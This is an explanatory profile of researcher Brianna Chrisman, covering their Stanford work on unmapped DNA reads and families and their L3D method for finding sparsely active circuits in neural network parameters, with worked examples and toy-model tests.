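# Brianna Chrisman: from Stanford bioengineering to mechanistic interpretability research

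## Who is Brianna Chrisman, and how did they come to AI safety research?

Brianna Chrisman trained in bioengineering, earned a doctorate at Stanford University in 2022 for work on human genome data, and later moved into AI safety research, which tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Chrisman's main paper on AI, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), introduced L3D, a method for finding circuits, the parts of a neural network that each carry out some small computation. MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, supported the work.

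### Yale, Google and Stanford

Chrisman graduated from Yale University in 2015 with a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering and applied physics, then worked as a software engineer at Google until 2017, before starting graduate school. In *Brianna C*, a mentor profile written for students on Polygence, they say they built machine learning algorithms at Google to predict how users would interact with advertisements. Machine learning programs work out their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

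Polygence, which matches school students with researchers for individual projects, shortens its mentors' surnames to an initial, but the identification is still secure. The *Our People* page of the Wall Lab, Chrisman's research group at Stanford, lists the full name with the same university, graduation year, former employer and doctoral program. The only difference is that the lab calls the Yale subject bioengineering.

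Chrisman joined the Wall Lab in the summer of 2018. Dennis Wall's group studies autism, and much of its output is software, including an app for Google Glass that helps autistic people read social cues and programs that look for signs of autism in videos of children. It also has a genomics team. Chrisman's field was computational genomics, which they explained to prospective students as writing programs that search DNA sequences and learn how genes relate to disease. In the third year of their doctorate, they were studying which genes play a part in psychiatric illness, which viruses people carry without knowing it, and how a virus evolves inside one person.

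At Stanford, Chrisman was also a teaching assistant for a graduate course in cellular and molecular engineering and tutored students with learning differences in quantitative subjects. In Bangalore, they ran a two-week AI course for high school students, covering supervised learning (training a program on examples with known answers), neural networks, language processing and computer vision. Before and during the doctorate, they volunteered with two programs for school pupils, one of which set up apprenticeships with people working in technology.

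AI safety does not come up in the profile. Chrisman's stated goal at the time was to become a research scientist at a biotech company and teach a community college course once or twice a year.

Stanford awarded the doctorate in 2022. The Polygence profile lists the same year, but Chrisman wrote it as a third-year student, so the date was probably a forecast. The dissertation, *Unmapped or untapped?* (2022), is about the DNA fragments that standard genome analysis discards. Wall was the main adviser, and Russ Altman and Ami Bhatt also advised and sat on the committee.

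What Chrisman did next is less clear. On 25 October 2023, Chrisman, He and colleagues published *Localizing unmapped sequences with families to validate the Telomere-to-Telomere assembly* in *Genome Research*. The paper continued the dissertation's work and listed two affiliations for Chrisman: Stanford's bioengineering department and the Nevada Bioinformatics Center at the University of Nevada, Reno. Co-author Juli Petereit also belonged to the Nevada center. Author lists don't give job titles or dates of employment, and papers often come out long after the research, so one can infer only that Chrisman had a position or some other formal tie there around the end of the doctorate or soon after. The center is part of a university, and whether Chrisman ever took the biotech job they had hoped for is unknown.

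### Parameters, activations and mechanistic interpretability

The field that Chrisman moved into has its own vocabulary, and most of it rests on a few facts about neural networks.

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as turning negative sums into zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs are good. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from an input. They change from one input to the next, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

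A very small network shows the difference. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one number in the middle, h, and one output, y:

h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y = 0.5h

The parameters are 2, −1 and 0.5. If both inputs are 1, h is 1 and the output is 0.5. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the sum inside the brackets is −1, which the rule turns into zero, so h and the output are both 0. The activation h changed with the inputs, while the three parameters stayed the same.

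Training needs a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Suppose the correct answer for the first input was 1 and the output was 0.5. If the loss is the square of the difference, it is 0.25. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased slightly. Here the rates are −0.5, −0.5 and −1. All three are negative, so a slight increase in any parameter would reduce the loss, and increasing the third would reduce it fastest. A training step changes each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its rate. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient changes the parameters to 2.05, −0.95 and 0.6, which raises the output to 0.66 and lowers the loss to about 0.12. Developers train large language models in broadly this way, with billions of parameters and enormous numbers of examples.

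For the second input, however, h is 0 and stays 0 if any of the original parameters shifts slightly, so no small change to them affects the output. Something similar seems to happen in large networks, where the output for a given input may depend on only some of what the network has learned. Chrisman and colleagues work from the assumption that, for any one input, many components of a model's parameters play no part in the result.

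A developer can read every parameter in a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. This matters for safety because, if developers could see which parts of a model produce flattery or refusals, they might be able to change those parts and leave the rest alone, and they would not have to judge the model only by its behavior in tests. However, researchers still disagree about what the basic parts are.

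Much of the research so far has looked for them in the activations. The most popular approach, sparse dictionary learning, learns a long list of patterns called features and then describes the activations for each input as a combination of just a few of them. A feature might respond to text in French or to the name of a city. Chrisman and colleagues object that this shows what a network has detected in its input but little about how the network detects it. That process depends on the network's parameters, so some researchers have turned to parameter decomposition, which splits the parameters, rather than the activations, into simpler parts. The idea that a network's parameters can be split into parts a person can understand is still a hypothesis, and the L3D paper presents it as one.

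### MATS and the collaboration with Sharkey and Bushnaq

Chrisman came to this work through MATS, which at the time stood for Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The program connects newcomers to AI alignment, governance or security research with established mentors. Each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and some fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. Many fellows publish their research. In December 2025, for example, new work by fellows covered ways to corrupt language models and AI agents that find exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts.

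The MATS web page for the paper by Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey lists Chrisman as an alumnus of the program but does not name a cohort. The paper is dated 2 April 2025, which would fit equally well with a cohort from the preceding winter or the London extension of an earlier one.

Lee Sharkey was probably Chrisman's mentor. Sharkey is listed last on the paper, which in machine learning is usually the senior researcher's place, and was already researching its subject. But MATS lists Sharkey only as a collaborator, along with Lucius Bushnaq.

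Both collaborators worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, when the paper appeared. Sharkey was already well established in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) had surveyed its unsolved questions, with Bushnaq and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere among the co-authors. Sharkey had also helped to write a 2023 paper on finding features in language models through their activations, and so had experience with the older approach before working on parameters. Bushnaq had written about the loss landscape (how a network's loss varies as its parameters change) and about how one set of parameters might contain many small circuits.

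Chrisman joined a line of research that had just begun. Also in January 2025, Sharkey and Bushnaq had published an earlier parameter decomposition method, with Dan Braun as first author. Braun later commented on the L3D paper. Chrisman was the first and corresponding author of L3D, which normally means they did the largest share of the work. MATS and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for it.

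The two collaborators have since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Sharkey still works on parameter decomposition. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a form of it that takes less compute and looks only for the components that handle chosen inputs.

It is less clear why Chrisman left genomics. The L3D paper explains the purpose of the field but not how Chrisman, its first author, came to work in it. The change may have been smaller than it looks from the job titles. Chrisman had worked in machine learning at Google and had taught neural networks to high school students. Their dissertation, like L3D, used a statistical method to find structure in more data than anyone could sort by hand. That similarity is an outside observation and does not show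 why Chrisman changed fields.

Chrisman's current position is also uncertain. As of December 2026, their last known affiliation was "Independent", which they listed on the April 2025 paper.

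## What did the Stanford research in computational biology find?

Like the dissertation, most of Chrisman's first-author papers at Stanford are about discarded DNA. A sequencing machine cannot read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into short fragments, and the machine records each one as a string of letters called a read. In Chrisman's data, each read was 150 letters long. Software then finds where each read came from by comparing it with a reference genome, a standard human DNA sequence of about three billion letters. Most studies throw away the reads that match nothing in the reference, which are called unmapped reads.

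Some unmapped reads come from bacteria or viruses, either in the person's blood or in the laboratory. Others are human DNA that the reference lacks. The usual reference, GRCh38, draws on DNA from only a few people and has large gaps, mostly in repetitive stretches such as the middles of chromosomes (centromeres). *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled in the missing 8 percent with a new assembly called T2T-CHM13.

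Chrisman's human genome papers all used iHART, a collection of genomes from about 4,600 people in 1,000 families with more than one autistic child. Wall's group had assembled it to study the genetics of autism. Chrisman, He and colleagues (2022) reported in *The human “contaminome”* that a typical sample had about 760 million reads, about 12 million of which matched the human reference genome, GRCh38, poorly or not at all. The team compared those 12 million with databases of known organisms. Typically, 37 percent still matched the human reference best, 21 percent looked like bacteria or similar microbes, 0.03 percent looked like viruses and 27 percent matched nothing.

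### Why whole families help

An unknown sequence in one person's reads could be inherited DNA or contamination, and that person's data may not be enough to tell which. Data from relatives helps because inheritance follows strict rules. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one, usually a patchwork of the two. A parent with the sequence on one copy will pass it to about half their children, and two siblings who received the same stretch of that parent's DNA will either both have it or both lack it. A bacterium in a bottle of laboratory chemicals instead turns up in the samples the laboratory processed with that bottle.

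Contamination could make relatives' samples look alike. The laboratory nearly always sequenced members of a household on the same plate, a tray that holds many samples, so one contaminated plate could give a whole family the same bacteria. Differences between siblings are more useful because, across hundreds of families, contamination would match how siblings inherited a particular region of a chromosome only by chance.

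### How to locate an unmapped sequence

In *A Method for Localizing Non-Reference Sequences to the Human Genome* (2022), Chrisman, Paskov and colleagues used those sibling differences to find where a sequence belongs in the genome.

They first cut the reads into overlapping strings of 100 letters and counted how often each string occurred in each person's reads. A string that long usually occurs at only one place in the genome, but it is short enough that anyone who carries it will almost certainly have a read containing all of it. One copy of a string in a person's DNA produces a count of about six.

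The team next did phasing, which meant working out which of each parent's two chromosome copies a child received at every position. They used DNA that matches the reference and a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden sequence of states from noisy observations. Kelley Paskov led the work on this model, and Chrisman was second author of the 2023 paper that describes it in full. Using the model, the team found 225,313 points where a child's chromosome switches from one of a parent's copies to the other. These points divide the genome into about as many candidate regions.

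The last step scores every region by how well it explains the counts. For one family f and one region r, the probability of the counts is:

P(K_f | r) = Σ P(g_m, g_p) × P(k_m | g_m) × P(k_p | g_p) × Π P(k_c | g_c)

Here k is a person's count, and g records which of their chromosome copies carry the string. The letters m, p and c stand for mother, father and child. The sum runs over every possibility for the parents, and the product runs over the children. The region r matters because the phasing there determines what each child inherited. Each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random counts around a known average.

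Suppose that a mother's count is 6, the father's is 0, and their two children have counts of 5 and 0. If we take the parents' counts at face value, the mother has the string on one of her two copies and the father lacks it. In a region where the children received different maternal copies, one child should have the string and the other should not, which matches their counts. In a region where they received the same copy, the second child should have it too, and the chance of a zero count when the average is six is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. This family therefore favors a region where the children received different maternal copies by about 400 to 1.

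But two siblings differ in their maternal copy across roughly half the genome, so one family rules out only the other half. The switch points differ between families, so adding the logarithms of the probabilities from hundreds of families narrows the location. The method returns the best region and any neighboring regions that are almost as likely. If the candidates lie on more than one chromosome, it leaves the string unplaced.

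The team tested the method on 198 DNA sequences that vary between people and whose locations were known. The method placed 96 percent of the strings that between 20 and 80 percent of people carried, and 90 percent of the placements were correct. The typical reported region was 870,000 letters long, about 0.03 percent of the genome. The method does badly on very rare or very common strings because too few siblings differ in whether they have them. The team used the same sequences to choose the width of the reported region and to measure accuracy. This can make the method look more accurate than it is, but the effect is probably small because there was only one setting to adjust.

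### Comparison with the first complete genome

Chrisman's team had planned to join the located strings into longer sequences to help fill the gaps in the reference. While they were still working on the method, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium released its complete genome. In the 2023 paper, Chrisman and colleagues instead used an improved version of the method, called ASLAN, to check that genome. The comparison is informative because the consortium assembled its genome from long reads, while ASLAN relies on short reads and inheritance.

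The team ran ASLAN on about 105 million strings from the unmapped reads of 727 families. It placed 79 percent of the strings of medium frequency but less than 20 percent of all strings. Many of the strings were rare and probably came from sequencing errors, contamination or a single family's DNA. Of the placements the team then analyzed, 49 percent were centered on a gap in GRCh38, far more than expected by chance.

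On most chromosomes, ASLAN's locations matched the complete genome for close to 80 percent of the strings. On chromosomes 13, 14, 15, 21 and 22, the match rate fell below 20 percent. Each of these chromosomes has one very short arm, and other researchers found in 2023 that these short arms swap DNA with one another. ASLAN assumes that DNA moves only between the two copies of the same chromosome, so it is likely to fail there. It also cannot detect a switch point inside a gap in GRCh38. The low match rate is therefore weak evidence of errors in the complete genome, which its makers had checked with several sequencing technologies.

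Later work had trouble with the same regions of the genome. *T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation* (2025), a study of Swedish genomes, examined reads from pieces of GRCh38 that had no assigned chromosome. In the complete genome, 84 percent of those reads mapped to the short arms of the same five chromosomes and of the Y chromosome, but the researchers could assign only 5 of the 126 pieces to a single chromosome.

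About 1.5 percent of the strings that ASLAN placed matched nothing in the complete genome. Many came from the Y chromosome, which that assembly lacked. Others clustered in a few places, including one near TBL1XR1, a gene that earlier research had linked to autism. Chrisman and colleagues suggested that a variant of the gene might be more common in families with autism, but they did not test this.

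The method was also meant to make the reference genome represent more of humanity. Chrisman and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that genetics had mostly studied people of European ancestry. They urged new projects to recruit at least some families, including a plan to sequence three million African genomes. But 83.5 percent of iHART participants described themselves as white, and few other collections have enough families with several children. Long reads have since offered a more direct way to diversify the reference. According to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*, a 2026 review, researchers have used them to assemble both sets of chromosomes from 65 people of diverse ancestry, with 39 percent of the chromosomes complete from end to end.

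### Bacteria that were really laboratory dirt or human DNA

The contaminome paper, again with Chrisman as first author and Wall as last, was about the unmapped reads that look microbial. Researchers disagree about whether healthy blood has any resident bacteria. Each of the 100 most abundant bacteria in the iHART samples appeared in more than 90 percent of them, which could look like evidence of resident bacteria.

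Chrisman and colleagues used regression to find which facts about a sample best predicted how much of each microbe it contained. The candidates included household, sex, autism status, sequencing plate and whether the sample was whole blood or a cell line grown from blood cells. For nearly all the bacteria, the best predictors were plate and sample type rather than household. Many were species common in water or in people's mouths. The team concluded that most of the bacteria had probably entered the samples during collection, storage or sequencing. This evidence is indirect because it comes from patterns across samples rather than from sequencing the laboratory chemicals on their own.

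In the data, 162 microbe species were more abundant in males and only 4 were more abundant in females, which neither infection nor ordinary contamination could explain. For many of these species, fathers and sons had similar counts. Sons inherit their father's Y chromosome, and GRCh38 contains only about half of that chromosome's sequence. Reads from the missing half were apparently assigned to bacterial genomes because those were the closest match.

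To find the sequences responsible, the team compared brothers and sisters who had the same autism status. They found 77,647 strings of 100 letters that were more common in males and 369 that were more common in females, and published them so other researchers could filter them out. This matters especially for autism research because autism diagnoses are much more common in males, so researchers making a careless comparison could mistake pieces of the Y chromosome for bacteria linked to autism.

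The paper left open whether some of the bacterial reference genomes contain human DNA by mistake. *Use of the CHM13-T2T genome improves metagenomic analysis* (2025) supports that explanation for at least some cases. Its search of the genomes of 5,258 bacterial species, along with fungi and other microbes, found more stray human sequence with the complete human genome than with GRCh38. Using the complete genome also reduced false detections of microbes.

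### Viruses in families, and a coronavirus study

Most people catch human herpesvirus 6 in childhood, but some inherit it as part of a chromosome because the virus inserted itself into an ancestor's egg or sperm cell long ago. In *Transmission dynamics of human herpesvirus 6A, 6B and 7*, Chrisman, He and colleagues (2022) used the reads of 4,568 people to distinguish inherited virus from ordinary infection. Someone who inherits the virus from one parent has it on one chromosome of a pair in every cell, so there is one viral genome for every two copies of the human genome. The team looked for people with about that ratio who also had a parent or child with high levels of the virus. They found 28, or 0.6 percent, split evenly between types 6A and 6B.

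A larger British study, *Inherited chromosomally integrated human herpesvirus 6* (2025), supports simple inheritance. About half of the participants with a carrier parent (172 of 338) were carriers themselves.

Chrisman and colleagues also found that viruses of types 6B and 7 were more alike between relatives than between strangers, even after excluding the suspected inherited cases of 6B. Relatives may infect one another at home, though they may also catch the same local strain separately.

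The team's most speculative proposal was an explanation for the intermediate levels of these two viruses in many of the cell lines. Laboratories make such lines by infecting blood cells with another herpesvirus, Epstein–Barr, which keeps the cells dividing. The team suggested that this process also lets types 6B and 7 insert themselves into the cells' chromosomes. But they did not find the same pattern in cell lines from 2,504 people in the 1000 Genomes Project. They thought the participants' ages or differences in how laboratories handled the cells might be responsible. The proposal is based on a pattern in one collection and has yet to be tested in a laboratory.

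Early in the pandemic, Chrisman also led a study of the virus that causes COVID-19. In *Indels in SARS-CoV-2 occur at template-switching hotspots*, Chrisman, Paskov and colleagues (2021) examined 16,662 viral genomes for indels, small insertions or deletions of genetic letters, which many analyses at the time ignored. They found 122 indels, which occurred in clusters, and attributed them to template switching, in which the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA jumps from one strand to another and lands slightly out of place.

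The indels tended to occur where another group's data showed the enzyme jumping. The team called the two sets of locations "highly correlated" but reported only p-values. With almost 30,000 positions in the comparison, those p-values imply a correlation of about 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. It is this low partly because most positions have no indel. The team also acknowledged that the enzyme might be jumping along a single strand, which would not mix the genes of two viruses.

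*Template switching and duplications in SARS-CoV-2 genomes give rise to insertion variants* (2021), a separate study of 347 insertions, provided better evidence for the link. Almost a quarter of the insertions were within five letters of a jumping hotspot, compared with less than a tenth expected by chance.

### Autism and the microbiome

Chrisman also studied autism and gut bacteria more directly. In a 2018 first-author paper, Chrisman used autism's sex ratio and its rate of recurrence in families to study how it is inherited. In *Improved detection of disease-associated gut microbes using 16S sequence-based biomarkers*, Chrisman, Paskov and colleagues (2021) worked with a bacterial gene that researchers commonly use to identify species.

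Chrisman had a smaller part in *Multi-angle meta-analysis of the gut microbiome in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (West, Yin and colleagues, 2022), as sixth of 18 authors. The first author worked at Second Genome, a microbiome company. Earlier studies had reported many differences between the gut bacteria of autistic and non-autistic children, but the differences varied from study to study. The team reanalyzed 13 datasets covering 690 children. When they left out children with bowel problems, which are common in autism, many differences disappeared and a few new ones appeared. Some may have disappeared only because the smaller sample made them harder to detect. Still, researchers who ignore bowel problems, age or sex can easily attribute their effects to autism.

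Kamitaki, Handsaker and colleagues (2026) have since used unmapped reads to study bacteria on a much larger scale. In *Human and bacterial genetic variation shape oral microbiomes and health*, they analyzed reads from the saliva of 12,519 people in another autism collection. Saliva is a better source than blood because it actually contains many bacteria, and a median of 8.4 percent of the reads did not match the human reference. The team found 11 places in the human genome where common variants affect the mix of bacteria in the mouth. One contains the gene for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that digests starch. People have between 2 and 32 copies of this gene, and in a separate British dataset each extra copy was associated with 2.1 percent higher odds of wearing dentures. Autism status explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in a typical bacterial species.

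## How does L3D find circuits in a network's parameters?

L3D searches for ways of changing a network's parameters that strongly affect its output for some inputs and barely affect it for others. Each of these is a direction in parameter space, meaning a list with one number per parameter that sets how far each parameter moves relative to the others. Chrisman and colleagues call these directions subnetworks, though they are not groups of neurons that one could cut out of the network.

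### Why study parameters rather than activations?

Sparse dictionary learning, which describes activations as combinations of a few features, loses much of the information in them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Chrisman and colleagues add that the approach has trouble with features that do not lie along a single direction.

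Better dictionaries might reduce these errors, but a feature would still be the result of a computation, not the computation itself. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (AXRP, 2025), Sharkey gave the example of the features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen, which tend to point in similar directions. A dictionary that lists them as separate items doesn't explain the similarity. Sharkey hypothesized that some later part of the network applies the same German-related computation to all of them, and argued that researchers should therefore look for that computation. Sharkey also conceded that the computations might have unexplained similarities of their own.

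There is a practical argument too. Some activation-based methods, such as transcoders, train a simpler function to imitate a layer of the network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this function has a different mathematical form from the layer, so a researcher who understands it may still not know which of the network's parameters to edit, or how the network will behave on a different kind of data.

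Even if the parameters do split into simpler parts, researchers might be able to describe only a subnetwork's end results. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a subnetwork would then be any more informative than a feature. The concern applies to L3D because it picks out subnetworks by their effect on the output, and researchers still have to work out how each subnetwork produces that effect.

### Three earlier methods

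L3D relies on the fact that a large network's parameters can change in many ways without changing what the network does. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this degeneracy, and they call a direction in parameter space that leaves the outputs unchanged a free direction. Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is w₁². At the minimum, where w₁ is 0, the other two parameters can take any value, so there are two free directions. Free directions can also interact. If the loss is w₁²w₂² instead, and w₁ and w₂ are both 0, either can move away from 0 on its own, but moving both raises the loss.

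The 2024 paper proposed the Interaction Basis, a tool that rewrites each layer's activations in new coordinates and drops the coordinates that don't affect the output. Chrisman and colleagues adopted the idea of degeneracy but not this tool. They reasoned that if a network has free directions across all its training data, it probably has additional ones for any subset of the data. For example, a direction that matters for sentences about animals might be free for sentences about the weather.

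Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, decompose a matrix that describes how sensitive one prediction is to every parameter. If p is the model's probability distribution over answers to the input x, and δ is a small change to the parameters W, then

KL(p before the change, p after it) ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and F(x) is the Fisher matrix for that input. The method approximates each input's matrix as a weighted sum of rank-1 matrices shared across inputs, with no negative weights. Every row of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same row, so each of these matrices corresponds to a single direction in parameter space. But F(x) has a row and a column for every parameter. With billions of parameters, it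 has quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel have to compress the matrices heavily.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Sharkey and Bushnaq helped develop shortly before L3D, decomposes the parameters themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write the full list of parameters as a sum of components and train the components toward three goals. The components should add up to the original parameters. For any input, the few components with the most estimated influence should reproduce the network's output on their own. Each component should also be simple, which in practice means low rank.

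APD allows several components to share the same parameter. This matters because networks seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Circuits may overlap in the same way. A single fact, such as the sky being blue, might also be spread over many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one direction in parameter space. APD's drawback is that every component needs as much memory as the whole model. The APD paper thanks Chrisman for their feedback.

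L3D instead decomposes a gradient, which has one entry per parameter and is therefore far smaller than a Fisher matrix. L3D's subnetworks also do not have to add up to the original parameters, a requirement that Vigouroux and Sharkey still list in their 2026 version of parameter decomposition. Without this requirement, even a perfect L3D decomposition would explain how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters, but would not divide the parameters into parts that together make up the network.

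### Which gradient does L3D decompose?

For an input x and a reference output y, L3D computes

g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y), at W = W₀

Here f(x, W) is the network's output, W₀ is its trained parameters, and D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two outputs are. Chrisman and colleagues used a normalized squared error for networks that output ordinary numbers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for networks that output probabilities. The divergence takes the place of the loss in ordinary training, but L3D does not need correct answers because it compares one output with another.

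L3D has to compare the changed network's output with a reference other than the original network's output for the same input. The 2024 degeneracy paper uses that output as its reference, but at W₀ the two outputs are identical and the distance between them is at its minimum, so every entry of the gradient is zero and there is nothing to decompose.

Chrisman and colleagues considered three candidates for the reference output. A uniform output, with the same value in every position, doesn't reflect what the network's outputs normally look like and would favor subnetworks that affect unusually high or low values. The mean output comes from the data, but averaging can erase correlations and produce something the network would never output. They chose the network's output for another, randomly selected input. This output is always realistic, but the gradient depends on which reference is selected,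 and the resulting noise could slow training. In early prototypes on toy models, all three seemed to work reasonably well, but the team did not compare them rigorously.

With squared error, the average gradient over many random references equals the gradient for the mean output. Random references add variation around that average. This partly answers an objection from Matena and Raffel, who prefer Fisher matrices because the gradient for a single answer captures only a small part of a model's behavior. Each L3D gradient also captures only a small part, but that part changes every time an input gets a new reference.

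### The algorithm, step by step

L3D trains two matrices. V_in converts a gradient into a short list with one entry per subnetwork, and V_out converts such a list back into a gradient. Each column of V_out is a subnetwork. The original network's parameters stay fixed throughout. For each batch of inputs, L3D does the following:

1. Pair each input with the network's output for another input, picked at random from the batch.
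2. Compute the gradient g for each pair.
3. Multiply it by V_in to get one entry per subnetwork.
4. Keep the largest entries in the whole batch, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero.
5. Multiply the result by V_out to get a reconstructed gradient, ĝ.
6. Measure the reconstruction error and adjust V_in and V_out slightly to reduce it.

In symbols, the reconstruction and its error are

ĝ = V_out Λ V_in g

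L = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

The matrix Λ keeps the chosen entries and removes the rest, and the double bars stand for length (the square root of the sum of squares). An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and keeping no entries would give an error of 1. After each adjustment, L3D rescales the subnetworks to length 1, which keeps the numbers in the two matrices at a similar scale.

Step 4 makes the subnetworks sparsely active. Chrisman and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of entries. With 32 inputs and 10 subnetworks, L3D keeps 32 of the 320 entries, an average of one per input. Because L3D selects entries across the batch, it might keep three for one input and none for another.

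Using two matrices helps when subnetworks overlap. Suppose one subnetwork is (1, 0), another points along (1, 1), and a gradient also points along (1, 1). The second subnetwork alone can reproduce the gradient. If L3D measured how well the gradient lined up with each subnetwork, (1, 0) would also get a sizable entry, since the two directions are only 45 degrees apart. With a separate V_in, L3D can learn to give (1, 0) an entry of zero for this gradient.

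A circuit that the network uses for every input fits poorly into this scheme because it would always take up one of the few available places. Chrisman and colleagues compare such a circuit to "scaffolding" for more specific ones and leave open whether a decomposition should include it.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two parameters, W = (2, 3), and two outputs, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. Let the subnetworks be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each one changes a single parameter, and let L3D keep one entry per input. With plain, unnormalized squared error, the gradient is

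g = (2x₁(w₁x₁ − y₁), 2x₂(w₂x₂ − y₂))

For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0). Its reference here is (0, 3), the network's output for the input (0, 1). The gradient is (4, 0), which the subnetwork (1, 0) reproduces perfectly. The two outputs differ in both positions, but the gradient's entry for w₂ is zero because x₂ is 0, so changing w₂ can't bring the output closer to the reference.

The input (1, 1) gives the output (2, 3). The gradient against the reference (0, 0) is (4, 6). L3D keeps the 6 and drops the 4, which leaves an error of 4/√52, or about 55 percent.

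A subnetwork pointing along (4, 6) would remove that error, but it would reproduce the gradient (4, 0) with an error of about 83 percent. The better choice depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are rarely active together, most gradients will be nonzero in only one position, so training will favor the subnetworks (1, 0) and (0, 1), and L3D can separate the two computations.

The gradient also depends on the reference. If the reference for (1, 1) is (2, 0), the gradient is (0, 6). The entry for w₁ is zero because the output and the reference agree in that position, even though w₁ produced half of the output. Chrisman and colleagues therefore measure how much a subnetwork matters for an input by averaging the size of its entry in V_in g over many references. For the two references used here with (1, 1), the average is 2 for the subnetwork (1, 0) and 6 for (0, 1).

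### Keeping the subnetworks small

In a real model, V_in and V_out would be enormous, because each has one number for every combination of parameter and subnetwork. For a million parameters and 100 subnetworks, that is 100 million numbers per matrix. L3D saves memory by requiring each subnetwork to have low rank within each of the network's parameter matrices. It does this with a Tucker decomposition, which for a single matrix has the form

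v ≈ A G Bᵀ

G is a small core matrix, and A and B expand it to full size. A 250-by-250 matrix has 62,500 entries, while a 25-by-25 G and its A and B together have 13,125, about a fifth as many. The same method works for parameters arranged in more than two dimensions, as in many image models, with one expanding matrix for each dimension. The limit applies to each parameter matrix separately, so a subnetwork can still extend across several layers.

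Chrisman and colleagues also expected real circuits to have low rank, because a circuit handles fewer features than the whole network. This is plausible, but L3D assumes it by limiting the rank of each subnetwork. If a circuit's true rank is above that limit, L3D can only approximate the circuit or split it among several subnetworks.

### Changing the network along a subnetwork

Once L3D has found a subnetwork v, a researcher can test it by moving the parameters in that direction and running the network again:

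f(x, W + δv)

The number δ sets the size of the change. In the worked example, moving by −2 along (1, 0) sets w₁ to zero, which switches off one computation without affecting the other. The output for (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (0, 0), while the output for (0, 1) stays at (0, 3). L3D is equally likely to learn a subnetwork as v or −v, so a researcher may have to try moving in both directions.

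That example works for a change of any size because each output is a simple multiple of one parameter. In general, a gradient describes only what happens very close to the current parameters. In the small network from earlier, with h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and y = 0.5h, the gradient for the input (0, 1) is zero for every parameter, so L3D would treat the whole network as irrelevant to that input. But if the parameter −1 rose to 1, h would become 1 and the output would rise from 0 to 0.5. A large enough change along a subnetwork can therefore alter the output for inputs that L3D treated as unrelated to it. Gradients can also miss a joint effect that neither of two subnetworks has alone, as with the loss w₁²w₂². APD also uses gradients to choose components, but it is less exposed to this problem because it then runs the network with only those components and checks the output. L3D never runs a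 modified network during training.

L3D depends on local estimates often remaining accurate over larger changes, which Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge is a "somewhat surprising phenomenon". They point to two techniques that benefit from it. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. Steering vectors, which researchers calculate from the difference between the activations for two inputs, can push a model toward a behavior even when scaled up well beyond that difference. Both techniques change activations, so they are only indirect evidence about changes to parameters. The team's interventions on toy models test this more directly.

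Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local estimates work because today's large networks have many more parameters than they need, so the loss changes gently around the trained values. A future training method that packed circuits more tightly might remove this slack, and L3D could then stop working.

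## What did the tests of L3D show, and what has followed?

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models, networks small enough that researchers know roughly which circuits to expect, and it found the expected circuits in all of them. They also tried it on one block each of a small language model and a small image model. Those results are harder to judge because nobody knows which circuits the blocks should contain.

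### Circuits in four toy models

In every toy model the inputs were sparse, so most of the values in a sample were zero. The first was the toy model of superposition, a standard test in the field. It has to copy five inputs to five outputs through a hidden layer of two numbers, so the inputs must share that layer. The team had L3D learn five subnetworks, and each one handled a single input. The subnetworks' directions were almost parallel to those the network used. The reconstruction error was 19 percent, which the team attributed to interference between inputs active at the same time.

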